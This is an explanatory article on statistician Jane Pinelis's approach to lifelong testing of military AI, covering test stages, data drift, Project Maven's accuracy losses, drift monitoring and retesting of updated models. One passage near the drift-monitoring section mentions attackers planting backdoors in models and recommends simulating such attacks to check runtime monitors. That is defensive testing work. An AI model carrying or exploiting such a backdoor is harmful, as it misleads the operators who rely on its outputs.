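# Jane Pinelis on testing military AI throughout its life: data drift, model updates and retesting

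## What does Jane Pinelis want to change in how military AI is tested?

Jane Pinelis is a statistician who led the testing of artificial intelligence at the US Department of Defense and now works at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a research center that works largely for the government. Her field is test and evaluation, which means measuring how a system performs and judging whether that is good enough for its purpose. The Pentagon developed its test procedures for trucks, ships and aircraft. Pinelis argues that AI needs different ones, because testers can try only a small part of the situations an AI system will meet in use. She thinks testing has to start earlier, happen more often and continue after the system is fielded, meaning that military users have it in operation.

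Pinelis holds a doctorate in statistics from the University of Michigan and has spent most of her career on operational testing, according to her biography at CSIS, a Washington think tank. She led the design and analysis of a widely publicized Marine Corps study on integrating women into combat roles. She also managed the test science team that supports the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees operational testing for the Pentagon. She then became the first test director of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to process drone video. According to Scale AI, she set up the project's framework for evaluating models submitted by vendors. (Palantir's Maven Smart System, which carries the project's name, has since been used in combat, as Kane and Chaudhry report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026).) She next ran testing at the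 Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which made her its first chief of AI assurance (Potomac Officers Club, *Jane Pinelis to Lead AI Assurance at DOD's Joint AI Center*, 2022). She kept that title when the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) absorbed the center later in 2022. By the summer of 2023 she was chief AI engineer of a branch of the Applied Physics Laboratory, and that August she gave the podcast ChinaTalk an hour-long interview on AI assurance, *How Can the Pentagon Trust AI?* (2023).

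### The traditional order of tests

The Pentagon has traditionally tested new systems in two stages. Developmental testing comes first, while engineers are still designing and building the system. Testers look for faults and check the system against its specifications. Pinelis directed this work for Maven's models, including those for computer vision, according to AIAA's *Yevgeniya "Jane" Pinelis*. Operational testing follows, with real users in realistic conditions, to see whether the system does its mission. The system then goes to the troops and enters sustainment, the years in which they use it, technicians maintain it and developers update it.

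Most of the testing is over by then, but some continues. Dave Coppler of the Air Force's 46th Test Squadron told a workshop in June 2022 that his squadron supports systems throughout their life cycle and checks that upgrades do not break what worked before, according to the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023). Retesting after an upgrade is therefore not new, but the traditional order works less well when a system's performance can change without one.

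Some existing tests also do not work for AI. In *DOD faces workforce challenges for AI test and evaluation*, Harper quotes Jon Elliott, who was chief of test and evaluation at the CDAO while Pinelis headed AI assurance there. Elliott gave the example of a truck, which the military drives 5,000 miles round a track to find out how reliable it is. He said testers need to understand why that does not work for an AI system or an autonomous ground vehicle.

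Suppose the truck finishes the 5,000 miles without a breakdown. If breakdowns come at a steady rate per mile, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 5,000, or one every 1,670 miles. That figure is useful away from the track because axles and gearboxes wear out in roughly the same way on any comparable road. But driving software doesn't wear out, and on the track it meets the same bends and the same fence on every lap. After the first few laps, the tester learns almost nothing more about it, because the track never presents new situations such as a snow-covered lane marking or a cyclist at dusk.

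### Testing a fraction, from cradle to grave

Pinelis (2021), in *Progress in Test and Evaluation of AI-enabled Systems in the DoD*, made the general argument on one slide of a talk that October, while she was still test chief at the JAIC. The military gives AI dynamic, loosely bounded tasks in which success is hard to define or measure and failures are catastrophic. Testers can cover only a fraction of the "operational space", the whole range of conditions in which a system may have to work, and it is "difficult to impossible" to generalize from the conditions they test to the rest. She concluded that the department must build an adaptive test process into the system's entire life, from "cradle to grave".

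A hypothetical model that finds vehicles in drone video might need testing at five altitudes, in four kinds of weather and four kinds of light, over six terrains, and on ten types of vehicle. That makes 4,800 combinations. Testing each with twenty video clips would mean filming and labeling 96,000 clips, and those still wouldn't cover camouflage, damaged cameras or new enemy tactics.

A large operational space is a bigger problem when testing neural networks than when testing engines, because results from one part of the space are less likely to carry over to another. An engineer who has run an engine at freezing point and at 40 °C can be fairly sure how it will run at 20 °C. But a neural network that recognizes a truck in sunshine and in rain may still miss it on wet tarmac under a low sun. Michael Hind of IBM Research said at a June 2021 workshop that corner cases, the rare inputs at the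 edge of what a program must handle, can be well defined in ordinary software, but that machine learning developers often do not know what they are, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary*.

Elliott (2022) reused much of Pinelis's slide deck ten months later in *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities*. He kept the claim about the fraction but changed the description of generalizing from "difficult to impossible" to "difficult". The softer wording is easier to defend, because there would be no point in testing before fielding if test results never generalized. The premise about coverage has since become official guidance. When CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information center, presented a new Pentagon guidebook on developmental testing, it stated that comprehensive testing "is no longer feasible" for many AI components and AI-enabled systems.

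Testers will have to learn whatever they could not examine beforehand from the system in use, which leads to testing from "cradle to grave." In CDAO's information sheet *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (July 2022), Pinelis's office added that the military should keep monitoring performance because many AI systems keep changing, as do the environments and purposes they serve.

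### Four steps

Pinelis divides testing into four steps: the model alone, the model inside a larger system, the system together with its operator, and all of these on a mission. She listed them as four "pillars" at the 2021 NIST workshop and gave a fuller account at the June 2022 National Academies workshop.

Testing starts in a laboratory, where testers run a vendor's model on test data they have kept from its developers. A model can do well on familiar examples because it has in effect memorized them, so only unfamiliar ones give a fair score. Pinelis told the workshop that her office makes tools available to industry but does not share the test data.

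Testers look at four properties of the model here, and the first, integrity, means effectiveness. The measures Pinelis named include precision, the share of the model's detections that are correct, and recall, the share of the real targets that the model finds. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If a video contains 100 vehicles and the model marks 90 objects, of which 72 are vehicles, then precision is 0.80, recall is 0.72 and F1 is about 0.76. The F1 score doesn't show whether false alarms or missed targets are more common, and in a military setting the two have very different consequences.

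Confidence assessment measures how far a data point lies from the model's training data. A large distance is a warning that the model is working outside the range of that data, and the measure also helps people decide which data to label first. Robustness concerns natural disturbances such as blur or dust. Resilience concerns deliberate attacks, whether through inputs crafted to fool the model or through ordinary hacking, and includes the ability to diagnose an attack and recover from it. A good F1 score on clean images is no evidence of how the model will perform on dusty ones, and good results on dusty images are no evidence of how it will perform against an adversary who has studied it. Pinelis also spoke of "model competency", which relates to whether bench results hold up in a new operating environment.

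A model can pass all of this and still fail once installed. System integration, the second step, tests how it performs in a legacy system that wasn't designed for AI. The checklist on Pinelis's 2021 slides has five items: functionality, reliability over a set period, interoperability with other systems, compatibility with other applications in the same environment, and security. The faults at this stage lie in the connections between the model and the rest of the system. A detector that scored well on sharp still images may receive compressed video from the aircraft's old camera, or deliver its results seconds after the operator needed them. Laboratory testers would see neither problem, because they supply the images themselves and no operator is waiting for the results.

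The human-system integration step tests how the operator and the system work together. Pinelis organized it around a standard military decision-making loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and listed what can go wrong at each point. Operators may trust a system too much or too little, lose focus when it leaves them little to do, or use it for jobs its makers never intended. These failures can happen even when the model is accurate and the wiring is flawless, and they can kill people. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs an autonomy center at George Mason University, said on a panel with Pinelis that 36 fighter pilots died in one three-year stretch of her service, all because of problems that testing could have detected, such as poor interaction in the cockpit or misjudged pilot workload. AFCEA's *Industry and Academia Emphasize Vital Role of T&E* reports her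 remarks.

The last step is operational test, which CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) defines as representative missions in a realistic environment against realistic adversaries. This is the only stage where testers can find out that a tool works and its operators like it but it makes no difference to the mission, or that an opponent can defeat it with a trick nobody had thought of. Pinelis called this step the easiest, because the theory is well established and her office always had partners for it, and also the hardest, because operational tests of AI, especially of autonomous systems, are very difficult to carry out. She wanted testers to count the quality of decisions as part of performance, and her slides distinguish decisions about what something is, how to do something and which goals to set.

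The early steps are still useful even though the last one most resembles war. If a mission fails in an operational test and nobody has tested the parts, the testers cannot easily tell whether the model, the connection or the operator was at fault. Pinelis described the process as tailorable, with each step scaled to what the mission requires.

### Smaller tests, and more of them

Pinelis had been arguing against a fixed sequence of tests before she presented these steps. In August 2020, she said at a government technology event that her JAIC team avoided "linear" testing and instead used a process in which "you keep iterating until the product is good enough", as MeriTalk (2020) reported. Testers worked in the same team as developers, with the understanding that "you can make a product and then change it", and she wanted methods that were automated and repeatable. She called the aim "testing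 at the speed of relevance" and said the military should not take "so long that the system becomes irrelevant to the warfighter".

For operational testing, Pinelis proposes what she calls tactical testing, which means smaller, more frequent tests in several environments and against a variety of threats, each putting stress on one aspect of the mission. The National Academies summary presents this as a culture shift away from one big test at the end. Her 2021 slides describe a more conservative change, in which the small tests build toward initial operational test and evaluation, the formal test that a major program must complete before full production. So she was proposing to reduce surprises in the big test, not to abolish it.

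Small, frequent tests let developers hear about a fault while they can still fix it cheaply, and let testers use each result to choose the next test. But each small test gives only weak statistical evidence. Twenty trials without a failure are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 14%. Testers can pool the results of many small tests only to the extent that those tests concern the same model, and a team that keeps iterating changes the model between tests. Careful design makes up for some of this weakness. At the NIST workshop Pinelis named Design of Experiments, a set of methods for choosing a few test conditions that reveal the effects of many factors, and survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail.

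Pinelis says plainly in her slides that some failures will occur that testers did not foresee, so she wants systems to fail "gracefully". For example, a drone that loses its bearings fails gracefully if it hands control back to its pilot instead of flying on toward the wrong target. She also connects graceful failure with the safety of the tests, since testers can risk pushing a system into unfamiliar conditions if it is likely to fail harmlessly.

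### Accepting risk without excusing thin tests

Pinelis told the 2022 workshop that because nobody can test for everything, test culture needs to become more risk accepting and less risk averse. A program manager with a deadline could easily take that as permission to test less. The manager might then excuse any particular gap and accept whatever testing the team had finished in time as good enough.

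AI assurance, as Pinelis defined it at the workshop, combines test and evaluation with responsible AI, the Pentagon's term for keeping AI within its ethical principles. It provides the arguments and evidence on which people can base their confidence in a system. Elliott's slides shorten this to "Arguments + Evidence = Justified Confidence". On that definition, a commander who accepts a risk needs to have been told what the risk is. A commander can accept a failure rate that testers have measured and reported. If a condition hasn't been tested, testers should report it as unknown, and the system's use should be restricted accordingly. In June 2022 Pinelis also said that no system will ever be perfect, but that what the Pentagon gives its troops must be "an asset and not a liability", as reported in GovCIO Media's *DOD CDAO Defines AI Goals For Warfighter Support* (2022).

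Others who favor faster adoption have reached a similar position. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) urges the Pentagon to accept more industrial and operational risk in adopting AI, but it also wants testing modernized and warns that gutting it could discourage adoption and endanger soldiers' lives. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), who include Elliott and come from the CDAO and two research organizations, point out that uncertainty about testing and assurance may itself slow adoption. If that is right, there is less of a trade-off between speed and evidence than the deadline suggests.

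But justified confidence has no numerical threshold. Pinelis said in 2022 that different stakeholders need different levels of assurance, which is sensible but leaves open who sets the level. Participants at the 2022 workshop could not settle "what is good enough?" either, though Coppler suggested comparing a new system with what the military already had. The National Academies committee behind the workshop took a similar position in its full report, which gives the end user as much say as the developers and the test organization in how much testing is enough. Comparison with existing systems is a workable rule for a tool that replaces an older one, but it helps less with a system that does something new.

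Pinelis has acknowledged that her approach to testing cannot by itself hold back a decision made under pressure. In 2023, a reporter asked her whether the United States might one day field autonomous weapons that did not fully meet its standards. She replied that the working assumption was still that there was time to be rigorous, but that if the moment came and the systems were "less than ready", "somebody is going to be forced to make a decision", according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's AI Initiatives Accelerate Hard Decisions on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Producing evidence also takes people, and the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

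Pinelis spoke on the panel with Cummings after the Pentagon had reorganized and reduced its test organization. AFCEA reported that she said the government should enforce a set of testing policies for AI, a firmer demand than a change of culture. Under these policies, developers would have their models evaluated early, before they build on top of a mistake, and then often and in a repeatable way. She also called for test environments that combine real equipment with simulation, and for somewhere to keep the test data.

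## Why can a model that passed its tests get worse in the field, and how is that noticed?

According to the National Academies, Chad Bieber, one of the CDAO's testers, said at the June 2022 workshop that the models they were then handling did not change after vendors delivered them and the military deployed them. Because the software stays the same, any drop in performance must come from a change in the data the model receives or in what counts as a correct answer.

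Pinelis discussed this problem at the workshop as "domain adaptation", meaning a model's ability to perform as well in a new operating environment as it did in the laboratory. (Machine learning researchers mostly use the term for the techniques that achieve this.) The "model competency" step in her laboratory tests was a new way to assess this ability. When Rama Chellappa of Johns Hopkins University asked how her group would tackle the problem, she said they would do their best to train with the data they had, but that a lot of emphasis should go on learning after fielding. She may have meant retraining the model or just finding out how it behaves, but both require someone to collect data in the field and work out the correct answers.

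Olivia Brown of MIT Lincoln Laboratory told the same workshop that when nobody does this early enough, developers train a model, test it on data much like the training data, and deploy it. Her team often saw such models perform much worse after deployment than they had in testing. Her example was a model trained on upright chairs, which may do badly on a chair that has tipped over. Operators then lose trust, the system goes offline, and the developers end up redesigning it.

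Brown's model was always bad at tipped chairs, but the test set had none, so strictly speaking the model has not got worse. Users can't tell this problem from a real decline, but the two need different remedies. Brown recommends talking to operators before design starts and testing on deliberately altered data, which would have exposed the weakness. But no test before fielding can catch a change that has not happened yet. Deployed models are certain to meet conditions missing from their training data, according to *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter on the Department of the Air Force in the full National Academies study that followed the workshop.

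### How field data moves away from test data

Data drift is a change over time in the data a fielded model receives, compared with the data it was trained and tested on. To distinguish its kinds, let *x* be an input, such as a video frame, and *y* the correct answer, such as "tank". P(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y) describes how often each correct answer occurs. P(y|x) is the probability that *y* is correct given the input *x*. A test score is an average over the inputs and answers in the test set, so it predicts performance in the field only if these probabilities are about the same there.

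In the simplest case, called covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. Winter arrives, or the unit moves from desert to forest, but what counts as a tank stays the same. Suppose an invented detector finds 95% of vehicles in clear air and 60% in haze. If 10% of the vehicles in the test set are in haze, it scores 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. In a valley where 60% of them are in haze, it scores 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 60% = 74%. Out of 1,000 vehicles it now misses 260 instead of 85, although neither the model nor its detection rate in each kind of weather has changed.

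If the testers had reported the clear-air and haze scores separately, the unit could have predicted the 74% from a weather forecast. The single figure of 91.5% hides the weakness. But separate scores help only with conditions in the test set, so a test set without snow gives the unit no score for snow.

The mix of targets, P(y), can also change. Suppose another invented detector flags 90% of tanks and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles. If 100 of 1,000 vehicles are tanks, it raises 90 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so 83% of its alarms are correct. If only 10 are tanks, it raises 9 correct alarms and about 20 false ones, so 31% are correct. An operator who sees two false alarms in every three will probably think the detector has broken, though it still flags 90% of tanks.

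In concept drift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. If friendly forces capture a dozen tanks of a type that a model labels as hostile, the model is now wrong about those tanks, even though the pictures look the same. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes changes in how common an outcome is among the causes of concept drift. For example, a blurred shape is less likely to be a tank where tanks are rare.

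An adversary can cause any of these changes on purpose. Camouflage nets change how the pictures look, and inflatable decoys mean that what looks like a tank in a picture may not be one. Unlike the weather, an enemy looks for a model's weak points and can wait to exploit them until it matters. Bruce Draper of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, warned the workshop that defenses such as training a model on simulated attacks require a known threat and may fail against one that nobody anticipated.

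### Project Maven outside the desert

The best-known public numbers on a military model losing accuracy are about Project Maven, where Pinelis was the first test director. Most of them come from one reporter, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, who published a book on the project in 2026. Reviews and interviews that repeat her numbers therefore don't independently confirm them.

The early models were poor. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of their detections in Somalia were wrong. *Point, click, destroy* (The Economist, 2026) recounts that they labeled clouds as flying school buses and, the next year in Afghanistan, identified trees as people. As the models improved, it became clear that they did worse in new surroundings. Models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of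 green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

Something similar happened in Ukraine in 2022. Manson told The Wire China that the models could not recognize objects in snow or distinguish tanks with their turrets blown off, so they were no use for assessing battle damage. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The Americans collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, vendors retrained the models, and the scores began to recover. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson described the retraining as happening overnight, but she stressed to The Wire China that the recovery took time. Both may be true, because a training run can finish in a night, but one model might first need 10,000 accurately labeled images.

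The Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* cites Bloomberg figures from 2024 that suggest snow remained a problem. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. The human figure is valuable because, according to Manson, the Maven team had long struggled to judge its models without a human baseline.

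These percentages are all hard to interpret because the accounts use "accuracy", "success rate" and "detection score" without stating how much each measure reflects missed targets and how much it reflects false alarms. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven was still making ten wrong detections per square kilometer long after its deployment in Ukraine, or a thousand over an area ten kilometers square. A model could make that many wrong detections and still find every tank. The figures are still good evidence that a change of background can cut performance by half or more, but they can't be averaged or used to show a trend.

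According to more recent reporting, the Pentagon began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels, and has since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that can recognize a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy is still lower than anyone would want. Some of the boats have only one camera, and a drop of spray can interrupt tracking. She also told Bateman that automatic target recognition on the drones had not been successful.

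The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of Maven, has created formal criteria for evaluating such models and accredited two, one of them from Maven, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. Nobody seems to have published a newer breakdown of accuracy by terrain or weather. Even so, the system's use keeps growing, and in October 2026 the Marine Corps made it available to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

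### From unusual inputs to a measured loss

To notice a decline before the operators do, testers need a numerical baseline from the test data, such as the brightness and contrast of each frame or the features the network computes from it. They compare a batch of field data with that baseline. For a single measurement, they can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of frames below each possible value in the two datasets and finds the largest gap. If 10% of test frames and 60% of field frames fall below a certain contrast, the gap is at least 50 percentage points. With 500 independent frames from each dataset, a gap above about 9 points is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

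Choosing a test is harder for images, which need many measurements at once. Dolin and colleagues list several candidates but warn that these tests can have low power to detect a change. By February 2024, the CDAO's kit for testers included a software library of this kind, which evaluates datasets for "similarity, drift, and complexity".

A comparison of whole batches does not show which frames are the strange ones. For that, testers can use Pinelis's confidence assessment, and the Mahalanobis distance is one common way to calculate how far a frame lies from the training data:

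d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here μ is the average of the training data, and the matrix Σ describes how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together. Suppose that brightness and contrast have a correlation of 0.9 in the training footage, so bright frames usually have high contrast too. A frame two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of about 2.1. Haze might produce a frame that is equally bright but two standard deviations below average in contrast. That frame has a distance of 8.9 because the combination is unusual, although neither value is remarkable alone.

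The measure can fail when the training data forms separate clusters. If half the training images show desert and half show snow, their average lies between the two, where there may be no training images, yet a new frame close to that average will look normal. Engineers can reduce the problem by calculating a separate distance for each cluster.

Next, people have to label some of the field data. Labeling the most distant frames first makes sense for improving a model, but those frames alone don't show how it performs overall. To estimate that, testers need a random sample, or samples of flagged and unflagged frames weighted by how common each group is. Draper advised having a person double-check a sample of a fielded system's outputs. This finds false alarms, but a missed vehicle leaves no output to check, so someone also has to look through raw footage.

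Suppose the labelers find 200 vehicles in random footage from the hazy valley, and the detector marked 148 of them. That is 74%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 80%, well below the 91.5% from the test. If there were only ten vehicles and the detector marked seven, the interval would run from about 35% to 93%, too wide to rule out that the model was doing as well as it did in the test. Estimating a rate near 90% to within two points takes about 750 vehicles, and more if many of them come from one convoy, because those vehicles share the same road and light.

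A drop in performance can be statistically significant but still too small to matter. Dolin and colleagues therefore want users to set a tolerance τ and test whether the old performance minus the new exceeds it. With a tolerance of five points, the results from the 200 vehicles show that the drop is too large, because even the top of the interval is more than eleven points below the test score.

### Alarms without losses, and losses without alarms

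Watching only the inputs would take much less work, because it needs no labels, but an input alarm doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen. If a unit moves to a base with red soil, every frame may differ from the baseline while the detector finds vehicles as well as before. Larger samples make these alarms more frequent, and operators tend to ignore an alarm that goes off every day. With 50,000 frames in each sample, a gap of less than one point is statistically significant. Successive video frames are also nearly copies of each other, which violates the tests' assumption of independent data.

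A model can also perform badly without the monitor raising an alarm. The captured tanks look like the hostile ones, so a monitor that compares pictures has no difference to detect. If tanks fall from one vehicle in ten to one in a hundred, footage that consists mostly of road and trees will hardly change. An attacker may also have planted a backdoor, a hidden fault that a particular pattern triggers. For attacks meant to degrade performance, the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) recommends monitors that check the AI's performance while it runs. It also recommends that testers simulate a backdoor attack to see whether the monitor detects it.

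Dolin and colleagues propose testing for lost performance only after a test for changed data has found something. This saves labels, but their test for concept drift also needs labels. A unit that waited for an alarm about changed inputs before labeling anything would never find out about the captured tanks. It is safer to label a small random sample at regular intervals, whether or not there has been an alarm.

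### Too few correct answers

Hospitals often learn eventually whether a patient had the disease, yet only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after deployment, according to a review that Dolin and colleagues cite. In a war, nobody may ever get close enough to a vehicle to check what it was. An analyst who labels the footage works from the same blurred image as the model and may make the same mistake. Thomas Strat of the drone maker DZYNE Technologies told the National Academies workshop that testers' reference answers are not always complete or correct, and that no accurate ones exist for areas the size of a city.

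Labeling is also tedious and expensive. Maven first used volunteers from the military services, some of whom got so fed up that they wrote expletives on the images, Manson told The Wire China. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now has a $700 million contract for labeling alone.

Often the data doesn't reach the labelers. When the Maven team wanted to build a model for hunting submarines, it found that the Navy's P-8 patrol planes wiped their hard drives after every mission. The National Academies committee warned that many forward units will lack the bandwidth to send footage home, especially in a crisis. Bieber pointed out that engineers can't simply add recording equipment to a finished AI system, because that might change how the software operates. The committee therefore wants the Air Force to make recording usable data a requirement for its aircraft and sensors.

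Bieber proposed testing systems where they are used. He described the CDAO's vision of a "suitcase" test kit, with which testers could measure a model on site, assess its competency there and probably "tune results" to local conditions. A team with such a kit could drive its own trucks through the hazy valley, log their positions and have a set of correct answers by the evening, but it couldn't do the same with the enemy's newest tank.

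## When must an updated model be tested again, and how much?

Any change to a model or its surroundings puts some of its earlier test results in doubt. Repeating every test after every change would be safest, but few programs could afford it, so testers must work out which results still hold.

### What should trigger retraining

An alarm from the software that monitors a model's data is often the first sign that the model needs an update. Many companies then retrain automatically by refitting the old model to newer data. In *Improving Automated Retraining of Machine-Learning Models*, Brower-Sinning describes a 2021 project at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute to improve on this. She objects that refitting treats new data just like the original training data, takes no account of why the model did badly, and offers no reasoned way to combine the two sets of data.

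Her team studied two triggers for retraining, general data drift and the appearance of new classes of object. They proposed adding a step between detecting a trigger and retraining the model, in which software would compare field data with development data, identify where the model had failed and the consequences of its misses, and select data for retraining. Data scientists do this by hand, and it takes up much of their time.

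If a drone's pictures have blurred because its lens is dirty, someone should clean the lens, since a model retrained on blurred pictures may do worse on sharp ones. If they have blurred because the unit has moved to a foggy coast, retraining makes sense. If the enemy has introduced a new kind of vehicle, the model may need a new category, which refitting won't add. The institute planned to compare its software's recommendations with a data scientist's on a simple set of colors and a public set of clothing pictures, both much easier tests than drone video would be.

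### Four kinds of change

Retraining on new data changes the weights that the model applies to every image. A detector retrained on snow scenes can therefore get worse in the desert, so all its laboratory scores are in doubt. Most of the system integration results still hold if the new version takes the same images and produces output in the same format and at the same speed. The results with operators may not hold, because operators who have learned to double-check the old model in deep shadow won't know where the new one fails.

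A new sensor or host system, such as a different camera or aircraft, doesn't by itself change the model, but the old scores apply only to the old camera. Testers need to score the model again on images from the new camera and repeat the integration tests. If the new aircraft has a weaker computer, engineers may also have to compress the model, which in effect makes it a different model.

A new mission may change the standard that the same equipment has to meet. A detector that misses one truck in ten may be fine for estimating traffic on a supply route, but not for checking that a road is empty before a strike. Testers can reuse the laboratory scores if they reported them separately for each condition and type of object. They need to repeat the tests with operators and on missions, because people will now use the detector's output for different decisions.

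When a supplier replaces the model, or the military replaces the supplier, testers keep their test data and tools but have almost no evidence about the new model. The Pentagon now changes its mix of suppliers often. In August 2026 it added Grok and ChatGPT to a generative AI portal that already offered Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). In May it had made agreements with several companies for its classified networks, partly to "prevent AI vendor lock" (Federal News Network, 2026, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*). The agreements left out Anthropic, the first AI company to deploy its models on those networks. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use. The military can therefore drop a model for reasons unrelated to its test scores, and at a time that doesn't suit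 testers.

### Frozen models and models that keep learning

Bieber said in 2022 that delivered models did not change once deployed, which simplifies testing because each result applies to one fixed version. He also told the National Academies workshop about SmartSensor, a CDAO package for automated drone surveillance that could retrain rapidly. The Pentagon does not seem to have made a comparable public statement since, so it is unclear whether all its deployed models still stay frozen between versions. In 2024 the CDAO noted that developers must retrain or fine-tune models more frequently, which suggests more versions but not necessarily models that learn on their own. Pinelis had listed "learning systems" in 2021 as a research topic for the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA.

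If a model learns while in use, a test score describes it only as it was on the day of the test. Two drones that start with the same software may behave differently after a week over different terrain, and an enemy could stage misleading scenes for them to learn from. It is safer to let a copy learn while the tested version stays in use. Engineers can freeze the copy from time to time, test it and install it if it passes. The drone then adapts more slowly, but testers again have a fixed version to examine. Bieber said continuous development requires testing to run "at the same speed as the development process".

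### A higher score with new errors

Suppose testers score two versions of a detector on the same 1,000 images. The old version gets 880 right and the new one 900. The new version fixes 50 of the old errors but gets 30 images wrong that the old version got right. Those 30 errors are regressions, and a test that looks for them is a regression test.

McNemar's test shows whether the improvement could be luck. It leaves out the 920 images that both versions got right or both got wrong, and compares the split of the other 80 with coin tosses:

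χ² = (50 − 30)² ÷ (50 + 30) = 5.0

If the two versions were equally good, a value at least this large would occur about 2.5% of the time (p ≈ 0.025), so the improvement is probably real. If the testers had used a separate set of 1,000 images for each version, the same scores would have given a p of about 0.15. Using the same images makes the comparison more precise because both versions are tested on the same hard cases.

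The update may still be unacceptable. Suppose 60 of the images show missile launchers, and the old version recognized 54 of them. If all 30 regressions are launchers and none of the fixes are, the new version recognizes only 24, and the score on launchers falls from 90% to 40%. A unit that hunts launchers should then keep the old version, even though the new one's overall score is two points higher.

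Testers can guard against this by setting a limit for each important type of target before they see the results. Rare types, however, often provide too little data to tell a real decline from bad luck. Five regressions and one fix, for example, give a p-value of only about 0.22 in the exact form of the test. Testers therefore need more images of the most important targets than a random sample would contain.

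### What a fresh start costs

Tests on stored images can show that a new version is better than the old one, but a commander may also want an upper limit on how often the whole system fails in realistic trials. By the same arithmetic as for the truck on its track, 300 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If developers deliver twelve updates a year and no evidence carries over from one version to the next, testers need 3,600 trials a year, which would keep a test range busy for 360 days at ten trials a day.

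Many good versions would still fail. A version with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. The Pentagon also has many systems to test. It reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by GAO, the congressional watchdog.

Testers can use fewer trials if they check the results as they come in. Suppose they want to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 5%, with a 5% risk of error either way. A plan with a fixed number of trials needs 181 and allows up to four failures. In the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, testers calculate after every trial how probable the results so far would be at each rate, and stop once the results are 19 times as probable at one rate as at the other. A version that never fails passes after 72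 trials, and one with a true failure rate of 1% needs about 107 on average.

Testers can reject bad versions quickly by stopping at the first failure. A version that fails one time in ten will last about ten trials on average. A version that keeps passing still needs all 300 trials, because a shorter run without failures does not rule out a failure rate of 1%.

Testers have to fix the stopping rule in advance. If they run an ordinary 5% significance test at ten points during testing and stop at the first positive result, they will find a difference about 19% of the time when none exists. They may also stop before testing some conditions, such as flying in snow. In 2021, Pinelis listed sequential test design among her research topics and named DOT&E and the Applied Physics Laboratory among the organizations working on it.

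Testers can also save trials by giving partial credit for old ones. If they count the previous version's 300 clean trials as 150, the next version needs only 150 more. With one full test and eleven of these shorter ones, the year's twelve updates need 1,950 trials instead of 3,600. But the amount of credit is a judgment, and giving any for the launchers would be badly wrong, since the old version's success with them is no evidence about the new one. Testers should check that both versions do equally well on stored images of the same targets and conditions before giving old trials much weight.

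Automated regression tests take the least work of these methods, because a computer can run every stored image through a new version overnight. It can also replay footage from old field trials if the model only analyzes images. If the model steers the drone, the new version's decisions would have changed what the camera recorded, so testers need a simulator or another flight. Automated tests also can't find failures on kinds of scenes that are missing from the stored data.

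### How a test set wears out

A test set's scores become less reliable the more often developers use it to choose between versions. Suppose twenty versions all have a true accuracy of 88% and make their errors independently. On 1,000 images, chance alone will typically move each score about one percentage point above or below 88%, and the best of the twenty will typically score about 90%. A team that picks this version will report a two-point improvement, though its true accuracy is still 88%.

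This can happen even if the developers never see the images, as long as they learn the scores. Withholding the test data, as Pinelis's office did, therefore only partly prevents it. Testers can also limit how many versions they score, keep a second test set for the final decision and add fresh field data. The CDAO told testers in 2024 to keep adjusting the split between training and test data, and to save some data for later because "you will almost certainly get it wrong the first time". In July 2026 NIST, a civilian standards agency, began a program that also tests volunteers' models on unseen data, in a "sequestered" environment, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026).

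### Tools and contractors for repeated testing

Pinelis had wanted automated, repeatable tests since at least 2020. One tool for this was a test harness, software that feeds test data to a model, collects its outputs and calculates the scores. To test the next version, testers have to do little more than swap the model. The JAIC worked on a harness with the Applied Physics Laboratory and military research organizations. It also planned a "T&E factory", a set of tools that would let non-experts test a model without knowing its inner workings.

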